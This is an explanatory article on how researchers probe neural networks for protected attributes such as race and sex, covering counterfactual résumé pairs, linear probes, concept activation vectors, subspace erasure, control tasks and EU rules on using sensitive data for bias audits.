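# Probing and correcting how neural networks represent protected attributes

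## What it means for a network to represent a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which law or policy limits how organisations may treat people differently. Neural networks now help to screen job applicants and assess loans, where those limits apply. A network holds long lists of numbers, with no field for race or sex that someone could read. Researchers want to know whether those numbers carry a distinction that the law names, whether the network's decisions depend on it, and how to correct the network if they do, or if they should but don't. Such work predates today's chatbots. In *Interpreting Social Respect*, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) tried to relate activity inside a language-processing network to concepts such as "gay", "straight", "male" and "female".

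A language model might screen the same résumé twice, once under the name Emily Baker and once under Lakisha Baker. Two inputs that are identical except for a detail signalling group membership form a counterfactual pair. The detail is called a marker. Here it is a name, but it can also be a pronoun or, as in one experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a college. If the model recommends an interview both times, an auditor can record that the outcomes match, but can't yet tell whether the racial association of the names left any trace inside the model, whether such a trace would change the decision for a different job, or whether the vendor's next update will undo the result.

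*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed in advance. Accountability here means that an identifiable party, the developer or the firm using the model, has to answer for whether the system meets those criteria, and that evidence can prove that party wrong. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor, and the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which a starting presumption (say, that the tool treats both groups alike) stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. The choice of presumption therefore decides who carries the burden of proof.

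### From a résumé to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of processing steps, called layers, then updates each list using information from the surrounding text, and the last layer predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it usually contains thousands of numbers.

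Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the network as two parts. The lower part turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the upper part turns h(s) into the output. Any information about the applicant's race that the upper part uses must be in the activations it receives from the lower part, though not necessarily in the activation of any single token.

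An activation with d entries is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. How far an activation h extends along a direction u is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), this is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If this number tends to be high for texts about women and low for texts about men, u is a candidate for a gender direction. The classic evidence for such directions comes from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding roughly the same vector takes the male word to the female word in both pairs.

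A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, w·h + b, and predicts one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as the applicant's sex, from the activations. It is separate from the network and does not change it. Researchers usually interpret a probe's good performance as showing that the model has learned information relevant to the label, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Belinkov adds that performance also depends on the choice of probe and the examples used to train it.

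The usual measure of a probe here is AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three résumés from women score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, and three from men score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1. The woman's score is higher in eight of the nine woman–man pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Few firms train a model from scratch. They usually take one already trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Harding gives the example of BERT, a 2018 language model trained first on general documents and then, with a small classifier attached, on sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Fine-tuning usually changes the network's weights, so the same résumé can produce different activations afterwards.

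### A category in law, a region in the network

The law names the attributes it protects and sets the limits of that protection. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but not left-handedness. The US employment statute, as published by govinfo, lets an employer hire on the basis of religion, sex or national origin, but not race, where that is a "bona fide occupational qualification", which roughly means the job requires it. Two attributes that look much alike inside a network can therefore fall under different rules.

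A network represents a protected attribute through tendencies in its activations, which come from training rather than from a written list. These tendencies are graded. An activation can lie slightly or far along a direction, and the researcher chooses the cut-off between "male" and "female". Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, distinguish a concept's definition from its prototypes, the typical instances that come to mind. The law mostly uses definitions. A language model learns from how people write, so it also absorbs their prototypes, which is why ChatGPT has tended to attach "she" to the nurse and not the doctor, even in sentences where that reading makes no sense.

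The distinction a network encodes may also differ from the one the label makes. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The activations did encode the board, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. A probe for a statutory category could fail for the same reason. It could also succeed only because it detects something correlated with the category, such as the social class that a first name suggests.

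Not every concept has a direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset are specified. Gender is one of their examples. One study they cite looked at word pairs such as "king" and "queen", another looked at sentences about nurses, and both called the result gender. Even with a fixed definition, "the gender direction" may not be unique, because the result can depend on the estimation method. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) applied two estimation methods to the same BERT activations and gender labels. The methods picked out different subspaces (sets of directions), and each subspace predicted gender as well as the full activation did.

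### Decodable, used, stable

Saying that a network "represents" sex can mean several things, and an auditor needs to distinguish between them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. An internal state may carry information in a format that later stages could easily read, yet have no effect on what the system does. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form, even though the rat doesn't use that information to find food. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that decoding can't show whether an organism uses a state.

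An attribute is decodable when a probe can read it from the activations, and it is used when the model's output depends on it. Harding requires both before calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must also be capable of misrepresenting the property, since such errors help to explain failures. *Representation in large language models*, a 2025 paper, has conditions similar to the first two but omits the one about error. Harding's toy case shows why use needs its own test. Given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", an imagined GPT-3 answers that the patient is unwell, but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers that the doctor is. One hypothesis about the model's internals is that it represents doctors as male. The way to test this is to alter the activation and see whether the answer changes.

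In practice, a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't appear to use. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained probes on image models that sorted simple shapes. The probes could detect the component concepts, but the models failed tests of whether those concepts caused the predictions. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that better tools for removing a concept might change this conclusion.

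Stability matters more to auditors than to philosophers. An attribute's status is stable if the findings about decodability and use both still hold after the model changes, for instance through fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues note that language models, unlike the universe physicists study, can be replaced while researchers are still collecting evidence.

| Decodable | Used | Stable | What it would mean for an auditor |
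|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Decisions depend on the attribute and still do after the update tested. Whether that is a breach depends on the rule for the decision. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The finding covers this version only. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The information is present but idle in this task, and stayed idle after the update tested. Other tasks remain open. |
| Yes | No | No | A pass now, but further training can change it. The next version needs its own audit. |
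| No | No | Either | The model may not draw the distinction, or the probe looked in the wrong place. |
| No | Yes | Either | Outputs shift with the attribute, so the probe has missed something. |

### Two demands that pull apart

Suppose the auditor finds that race can be decoded from the résumé and that the decision depends on race. That dependence is normally a fault in hiring, but the rules for other decisions may require it, because people want two different things from these systems.

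One demand, the unaware demand, is that decisions must not depend on the attribute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it formal equality in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* and credit it with guarding against arbitrary discrimination. The best reason for it comes from the résumé example, where Emily and Lakisha have the same degree and work history, and neither name bears on who can do the job. The demand is also easy to check, since any systematic gap across counterfactual pairs counts as a failure regardless of context.

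Awareness requires the model to recognise the attribute, so that it can avoid stereotypes or apply rules that lawfully treat groups differently. The best reason for requiring it is that a model blind to the attribute can't follow such rules. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues for awareness at length. Suppose a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and one applicant wears a baseball cap and another a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a model that gives both applicants the same answer has the law wrong. In Britain, under section 149 of the Equality Act, public bodies may have to treat some people more favourably than others to meet their duties, and meeting disabled people's needs includes taking account of their disabilities.

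Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treat any difference between groups as a defect. Their own benchmarks combine a first set of 1,000 questions where groups should get different answers with a second set of 1,000 where they should not. One score, DiffAware, is the share of the first set on which the model picks the right group. The other, CtxtAware, is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second set on which the model singles out a group. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on DiffAware, even though it is right on every question in the second set. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on CtxtAware.

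The case for awareness is stronger in some cases than others. The hijab question has a legal answer, but whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, one of the test items, is a political dispute. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may want other answers.

A single model could satisfy both demands by ignoring race in hiring decisions and considering religion when a dress code comes up. The demands conflict when an engineer deletes the model's representation of religion to keep it out of hiring, because the model needs that representation to follow the accommodation rule. Karvonen and Marks distinguish telling a model to ignore an attribute from removing its ability to represent it, and only removal carries this risk. Failing to represent an attribute can even increase bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) links a rise in implicit bias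 to models that read an ambiguous "black" as a colour rather than a race.

The right correction depends on whether the attribute must matter to the decision. If it must not, the correction should remove its influence. If it must and the model doesn't draw the distinction, the correction should strengthen that distinction. Zhang and colleagues suspect a further case, in which models can tell when group differences are relevant but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. The correction is then to get the model to use the distinction it can already make. Rudolph and colleagues point out that "de-biasing" is an unhelpful name for any of these corrections because it suggests an unbiased state that exists independently of anyone's norms.

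### Why matching outputs may not settle it

An auditor may not need to look inside a network, since the law mostly concerns how people are treated, and treatment is an output. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning the ability to query a system and observe its answers. They say this access gives the firmest evidence because nobody can dispute that the answers came from the system. It also exposes no trade secrets, and the same test works on any model, however it was built. They grant that it can't reveal some things, such as whether the developer followed good practice.

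Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. They argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, describe a mortgage model of roughly this kind. Its approvals were equal, but it still held racial information internally that could affect a decision.

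Even when everyone is honest, an auditor can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If the auditor runs 300 counterfactual pairs and no decision flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Over a million applications, that could be 10,000 decisions. This bound applies only to résumés, job adverts and instructions like those in the test. Evidence from inside the model can help predict whether decisions will also match on other inputs. It can't replace the output test, because a model that processes names competently will probably represent some of what they suggest about a person, and that representation alone doesn't harm applicants.

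## Building labelled examples and locating the attribute

To find out whether a network represents an applicant's race or sex, a researcher starts with texts for which that attribute is already known. The researcher runs them through the network, collects the activations and fits a direction that separates the groups. Much of the work comes before the fitting, because what the direction means depends heavily on how the researcher chose and labelled the texts.

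### Groups and markers

The groups should match the rule the auditor is checking, but the available data can force a cruder choice. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied race and ethnicity in clinical notes. Their dataset had five racial categories, but no patients were labelled Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander and only three were labelled Native American or Alaska Native, so they kept only the White, Black and Asian categories. In a second dataset, of machine-written toxic statements, they merged statements about Chinese people into "Asian" and statements about Mexicans into "Latino". Using a single direction for a merged group can hide differences between its members.

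Markers of a protected attribute can be explicit words ("a Black woman"), names, pronouns, dialects or affiliations such as a college or a church, and each kind can give a different direction in the model's representations. Hu and colleagues used clinical notes, some of which stated the patient's race outright while others only hinted at it, for example by recording that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. They trained separate linear probes on the two kinds of note in three language models. The probes were 90–94% accurate for direct mentions and 76–82% accurate for indirect ones.

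They also found the words that each probe's direction favours by multiplying the direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words. For Black patients, the direct probes favoured words such as "African" and "black", and the indirect probes favoured "Haiti", "Caribbean" and "Nigeria". Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in that dataset, so the indirect probes for White patients largely learned to detect Russians and favoured "Russia" and "Moscow".

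Dialect usually indicates the writer's own group, whereas an explicit mention of a group often describes someone else. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025) trained linear classifiers on texts that mention racial groups and tested them on tweets labelled by dialect. The average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08. Researchers probing a hiring model should therefore train the probe on the markers that real applications contain and report results for each kind of marker separately.

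### Pairs, neutral texts and splits

Templates make counterfactual pairs cheap. A researcher writes "X led a team of six nurses at a county hospital" and replaces X with names that readers associate with different groups. The names should match in the age and social class they suggest, or the pair will differ in more than race. If h(aᵢ) and h(bᵢ) are the activations for the two versions of text i, the average difference over n pairs is

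d = (1/n) Σ [h(aᵢ) − h(bᵢ)]

The nurses and the hospital appear on both sides of the subtraction, so whatever they alone contribute to the activation cancels out.

Neutral texts, such as an application signed only with initials, contain no marker of the attribute. They show where activations lie without one, and some later corrections need that value as a target. Near misses contain a marker word used in another sense, such as "black" in "black coat" for race, or "Jordan" as a country instead of a first name. They help detect a probe that has only learned to recognise the word.

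The researcher then divides the texts into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Both members of a pair belong in the same set, and so do all texts built from one template. Otherwise the test set would contain résumés that differ from training résumés only in the name, and the probe's score would no longer measure performance on new text. Suppose 40 names and 50 templates give 2,000 texts. Holding out 10 names and 10 templates for the test leaves 30 × 40 = 1,200 texts for training and 10 × 10 = 100 for testing. The researcher drops the other 700, which combine a training name with a held-out template or the reverse. This loses less information than the number suggests, because texts that share a template are not independent examples.

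Naowarat and colleagues use one set of data to estimate the directions, a second to train the classifier that scores them, and a third for testing. Earlier work often used the same data for the first two steps, which can make a method appear to work better than it does on new text.

### Real people's data under the EU AI Act

Templates also have a legal advantage, since an invented applicant has no personal data to protect. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data. The European Commission's list of these categories includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an auditor who needs only those two can work under the ordinary data protection rules.

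The AI Act has an exception that allows the processing of special categories of data to detect and correct bias, and the EU widened it in 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers may still process such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them), and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental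 rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but Cuatrecasas notes that both the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter test.

All users of the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
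- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Under the first condition, a provider should try synthetic pairs before using real applicants' records, and should record where the pairs fall short, perhaps because invented tweets imitate a dialect poorly. Read literally, the fourth condition stops a provider from giving the records to an outside auditor. The deletion rule also makes real records poorly suited to tests that must be repeated after every model update. The exception already applies so that providers can prepare for the requirements for high-risk employment systems, which start on 2 December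 2027. For the systems and organisations that the amendment added, Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

### Which activations to collect

A model with 32 layers produces 32 × 500 = 16,000 activations for a 500-token résumé. Most chatbots process text from left to right, so tokens before the marker have identical activations in both members of a pair, and a probe can't use them to tell the two apart. A probe at the marker may simply detect the word "Lakisha". A successful probe at the last token, just before the model answers, shows that the information has reached a position where it could affect the answer.

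Many researchers average activations over all tokens, which can dilute a cue that only a few tokens carry. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer found that this average gave concepts that matched the labels better than those from the activation of a single special token meant to summarise the text.

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each one and pick the best on the validation set. The test set shouldn't be used for this choice. With 32 layers and three token positions, for example, there are 96 probes, and the best will score well partly by luck. Using the last layer by default is convenient but risky. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) used it in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, and OpenAI's embedding models, the best in their study overall, performed no better than guessing on dialect. They suspect that information about dialect is lost before the last layer.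 Similarly, Naowarat and colleagues found that in HuBERT, a speech model, the speaker's identity is much clearer in earlier layers than in the later layer they mainly studied.

### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method uses only the average activations of the two groups, μ₁ and μ₀. The mean-difference direction is

u = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where the double bars stand for length. For counterfactual pairs, μ₁ − μ₀ is the average difference d from above.

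Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability that the text belongs to group 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 or 0 according to the true group. The first part punishes confident mistakes. The second discourages large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ on the validation set. With more than two groups, as in the work of Hu and colleagues, the method learns one weight vector for each group.

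The covariance-adjusted direction, known in statistics as linear discriminant analysis, is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation entry varies within a group and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the group.

An activation with just two entries shows how much this can matter. Suppose group A averages (1, 1) and group B averages (−1, −1). In both groups the first entry has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, with no covariance, and the values follow a normal distribution. The mean difference is (2, 2), so both entries get equal weight and the score is h₁ + h₂. It averages 2 in group A and −2 in group B, a gap of 4, and its variance in each group is 1 + 9 = 10. If we draw one score from each group, the difference between them has mean 4 and variance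 20. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(4/√20) = Φ(0.89) ≈ 0.81

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z.

The adjusted direction divides each entry's difference by its variance, which gives (2/1, 2/9), or (9, 1) after rescaling. The score 9h₁ + h₂ has a gap of 20 and a variance of 81 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 90, so

AUC = Φ(20/√180) = Φ(1.49) ≈ 0.93

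Using the first entry alone would give 0.92, so the mean difference does worse here than ignoring the noisy entry. With enough data, logistic regression would find nearly the same direction as the adjusted method.

The mean difference is still useful for changing activations. Adding (2, 2) to every activation in group B gives that group the same average as group A, which adding a multiple of (9, 1) cannot do. The mean difference is also easier to estimate because it doesn't require a covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 entries, that matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, far more than a few hundred examples can determine without further assumptions.

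### Linear and nonlinear probes

All three methods assume that the network represents the attribute as a linear direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two versions of this linear representation hypothesis: a strong one, in which linear directions represent all concepts best, and a weak one, in which this is true only of some concepts. Among protected attributes, researchers had mostly tested the hypothesis on binary gender.

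Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested a much wider range of groups. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters from the BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet, DeepSeek, Llama, OPT, ALBERT and Pythia families, as well as OpenAI's embedding models. They averaged each model's last-layer activations over tokens, then trained a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer on the results. They scored both by the area under the precision–recall curve. Unlike with AUC, random guessing scores the share of positive examples, so 0.2 can be a respectable score for a rare group. In the table below, d is the difference between the probes in standard deviations.

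| Dataset | What the label records | Linear probe's score, by model family | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender, from the pronouns in a biography | 0.97–1.00 | No significant difference |
| WinoQueer | LGBTQ+ group in a handcrafted statement | 0.99–1.00 | No significant difference |
| StereoSet | Group in a handcrafted stereotype | 0.54–0.99 | No significant difference |
| CrowS-Pairs | Group in a handcrafted stereotype | 0.24–0.80 | Linear (d = 0.35) |
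| TwitterAAE | African American English in a tweet | 0.50–0.94, several families missing | Nonlinear (d = 0.55) |
| Jigsaw | Any mention of a group in an online comment | 0.16–0.60 | Nonlinear (d = 0.47) |
| SBIC | Group targeted by hate speech | 0.08–0.31 | Linear (d = 0.10) |
| ImplicitHate | Group targeted by hate speech | 0.11–0.23 | No significant difference |

Across all results, the linear probe was slightly better than the nonlinear probe (d = 0.08), a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The choice of dataset made far more difference than the choice of probe. The nonlinear probe did better on some models, including Llama-3.2-1B (d = 0.34) and Pythia-410m (d = 0.36), but it had no such advantage on other models in the same families.

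The TwitterAAE result is hard to interpret because training failed to converge for many models. On Jigsaw, the more interesting exception, the nonlinear probe may have done better because it captured the concept better or because it learned the annotators' habits. To distinguish these explanations, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained both probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, using mainly the models where the nonlinear probe had done well. After training on Jigsaw, the nonlinear probe led by about 0.12 on Jigsaw and by 0.04 to 0.07 on the other datasets, so at least part of its advantage came from capturing the concept better. After training on SBIC, it usually did worse than the linear probe, by as much as 0.14 on ImplicitHate.

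Jigsaw is also their largest dataset, with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC or ImplicitHate. The ties elsewhere may only mean that the nonlinear probe had too little data, so they are weak evidence that networks encode these groups linearly. The study's practical advice is still sound, which is to start with a linear probe and try a nonlinear one when there is a lot of data and a second dataset to check it on.

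### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from random counterexamples. So far this is just a probe. The method built on it, called TCAV, adds a question about the output: if we push an activation a little way along the vector v, does the model's prediction rise or fall? For an input x with activation h(x), the answer is the sign of

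S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

where f is the part of the model that turns activations into the prediction, and ∇f gives its rate of change with respect to each entry. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive.

In *Interpreting Social Respect* (2019), Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell applied TCAV to language for what they describe as the first time. They studied two versions of the toxicity model behind Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for abuse. Their concept examples included toxic and neutral comments about LGBTIQ+ people from the web, along with positive statements collected from members of those communities, partly at Pride events in Sydney and San Francisco. In version 1, both the toxic and the neutral comments had high TCAV scores, meaning that shifting the model's internal representation towards even a neutral mention of LGBTIQ+ people tended to raise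 predicted toxicity. Version 6, which the developers had trained to reduce this bias, had very different scores for the two kinds of comment, and much lower scores than version 1 for the positive statements.

A probe alone would have missed this, because it could have detected the identity terms in both versions. The TCAV score showed how the toxicity prediction responded to those terms. But the score measures only the response to tiny changes along a direction that may also represent something else, so it does not replace the causal tests described later.

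Some researchers use "concept activation vector" to mean only the classifier, as Schröder, Schulz and Hammer did in 2025 when they compared it with two alternatives. The first, a concept bottleneck, is a small network that must match the identity labels at one layer while also solving its main task. The second, a bias subspace, needs no training. For each group, the researcher averages the activations of a few defining words and subtracts the average over all the groups. This extends the mean difference to more than two groups.

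Concept activation vectors scored an F1 of 0.91 when trained and tested on the BIOS biographies. When they were trained on a different dataset, their score on BIOS fell to 0.45, and the bottleneck's fell from 0.92 to 0.11. The trained methods did best on groups that were common in the training data, while bias subspaces did better on marginalised groups than on majority ones. Bias subspaces did poorly when a text mentioned both men and women, because they define each gender by contrast with the other. For a rare group with few labelled examples, a short list of defining words may still be a better starting point.

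### Sparse autoencoder features

Every method so far needs the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", which a model might represent as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", but probably not "baseball". In its basic form, the autoencoder calculates

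fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)  and  ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, fᵢ is the strength with which it is present, and ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, b and dᵢ to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero.

Researchers call each direction and its strength a feature, and they work out what it responds to after finding it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept referring to the bridge.

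To look for a protected attribute, a researcher can run the labelled texts through the autoencoder and rank its features by how well each one separates the groups. This may reveal distinctions that nobody labelled, such as separate features for Caribbean countries and for the word "Black", which a probe would combine into one score. But the autoencoder may have no feature for the attribute. Naowarat and colleagues leave sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because these methods can reveal interpretable concepts after the fact but can't target a chosen one. An auditor checking a statutory category should start with a probe, then use the autoencoder to find out which distinctions the probe has combined.

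### Race cues spread over many units

The units of the original network offer another view of what a probe direction contains. Hu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which come from companies in the US, France and China. Each layer of these models includes a block of thousands of neurons. Every neuron j has a fixed output vector vⱼ, and the block's output for an input x is the sum

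Σ aⱼ(x) vⱼ

where aⱼ(x) is how active neuron j is. Hu and colleagues took the probe direction for each racial group and measured the cosine similarity between it and every vⱼ in the last four layers. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They examined the top 20 neurons and kept those whose favoured words clearly related to the group.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models break race and ethnicity into many facets, including group labels, places and languages, and spread them over many neurons. No single neuron stood for a race. In Llama, one neuron associated with the Asian group favoured "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing", and another favoured surnames such as Huang and Wang. One of the neurons for Black people favoured "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". In all three models, neurons for Native Americans favoured words such as "colonial". Reversing the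 selected neurons changed some of the models' guesses about patients' race, but considerable effects remained, which is consistent with race being spread over many neurons.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The neurons for Latino people responded clearly to texts about that group in Llama and Qwen, but those for Asian and Native American people responded weakly or inconsistently. In Qwen, the probe direction for Black people was associated with fragments of computer code and unrelated words, so the check on its meaning failed, even though the model's race probe was about 75% accurate overall. The search also covered only four layers and kept only neurons whose meaning a person could recognise, so the real spread is probably wider than the study could show.

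Hu and colleagues also asked each model to choose a patient's race from notes with only indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. A linear probe on Llama's activations was about 80% accurate on such notes, so the activations seem to have contained better information about race than Llama's answers reflected.

### What "represented in a subspace" should mean

After fitting one or more directions, a researcher may want to say that the model represents sex in that subspace. Naowarat and colleagues point out that people have meant different things by this. In work on probing, it has meant that a classifier can read the concept from the subspace. In work on erasure, it has meant that deleting the subspace removes the concept and leaves other information intact. They propose four measurements, which for gender, with profession as the second concept, are:

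- retention: how accurately a classifier predicts gender from the subspace;
- leakage: how accurately a classifier predicts gender from what remains outside it;
- purity: how badly a classifier does at predicting profession from the subspace;
- interference: how badly a classifier does at predicting profession once the subspace is gone.

High retention is enough to call an attribute decodable. Calling a subspace "the" gender subspace also requires low leakage, and an engineer who plans to delete that subspace needs low interference as well.

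The two-entry example shows why retention and leakage can conflict. The adjusted direction (9, 1) separated the groups best, with an AUC of 0.93, but deleting it leaves the perpendicular score h₁ − 9h₂, which still separates them with an AUC of 0.66. Deleting the mean-difference direction works better, although that direction separated the groups less well, with an AUC of 0.81. Only h₁ − h₂ remains, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the AUC falls to 0.5.

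Naowarat and colleagues compared two subspaces in BERT that predicted gender equally well, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. One came from logistic regression, which left a good deal of gender information outside its subspace. The other came from LEACE, a method designed for erasure, which left almost none. LEACE combines high retention with low leakage by measuring each activation with the adjusted weights and subtracting along the mean difference. However, it guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and it leaked on new data when they repeated the test on a fine-tuned BERT.

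Side effects can also be one-way. Deleting the gender subspace did not harm predictions of profession, but deleting LEACE's profession subspace made gender harder to predict. A subspace may also generalise poorly when the attribute has an open-ended list of classes. In HuBERT, a subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked poorly for 40 others, and fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same for other open-ended concepts, such as the world's languages. National origin, which US employment law protects, may be another such concept.

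*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of recovering concepts, sets a similar ideal. A representation should be complete, so that all information about the concept can be extracted from it, and exclusive, so that no unrelated information can be. But the representations it considers include curved surfaces as well as flat subspaces. Curved surfaces might be needed because, according to *How to track your tangent space*, concepts whose strengths are heavily correlated across the data can form nonlinear structures. Race is a plausible case, since country, language and group labels often occur together in text. Hu and colleagues used linear probes, which would not have revealed such a curve.

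## Deciding whether a probe result can be trusted

A probe for race with an AUC of 0.9 may have learned which names were in the training set, or which jobs those applicants held. A score of 0.55 may only mean the test set was small, or that few of its texts gave any sign of race. An auditor has to rule out these explanations before reporting that a model does or doesn't represent an attribute.

### Random labels as a control

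A probe has parameters of its own, so with enough training data it can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

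selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have got most of that accuracy by memorising words.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. Probes on ELMo's second layer were only slightly more accurate than probes on an untrained network (96.6% against 96.3%), but their selectivity was much higher (31.4 against 20.6). Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

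In a hiring audit, the control would assign each first name to a random group. If a probe can predict these groups on new résumés with the same names, it can recognise individual names, so its score on the real racial groups may depend little on race. Testing the probe on names that were not in its training data, as described earlier, mostly removes this problem.

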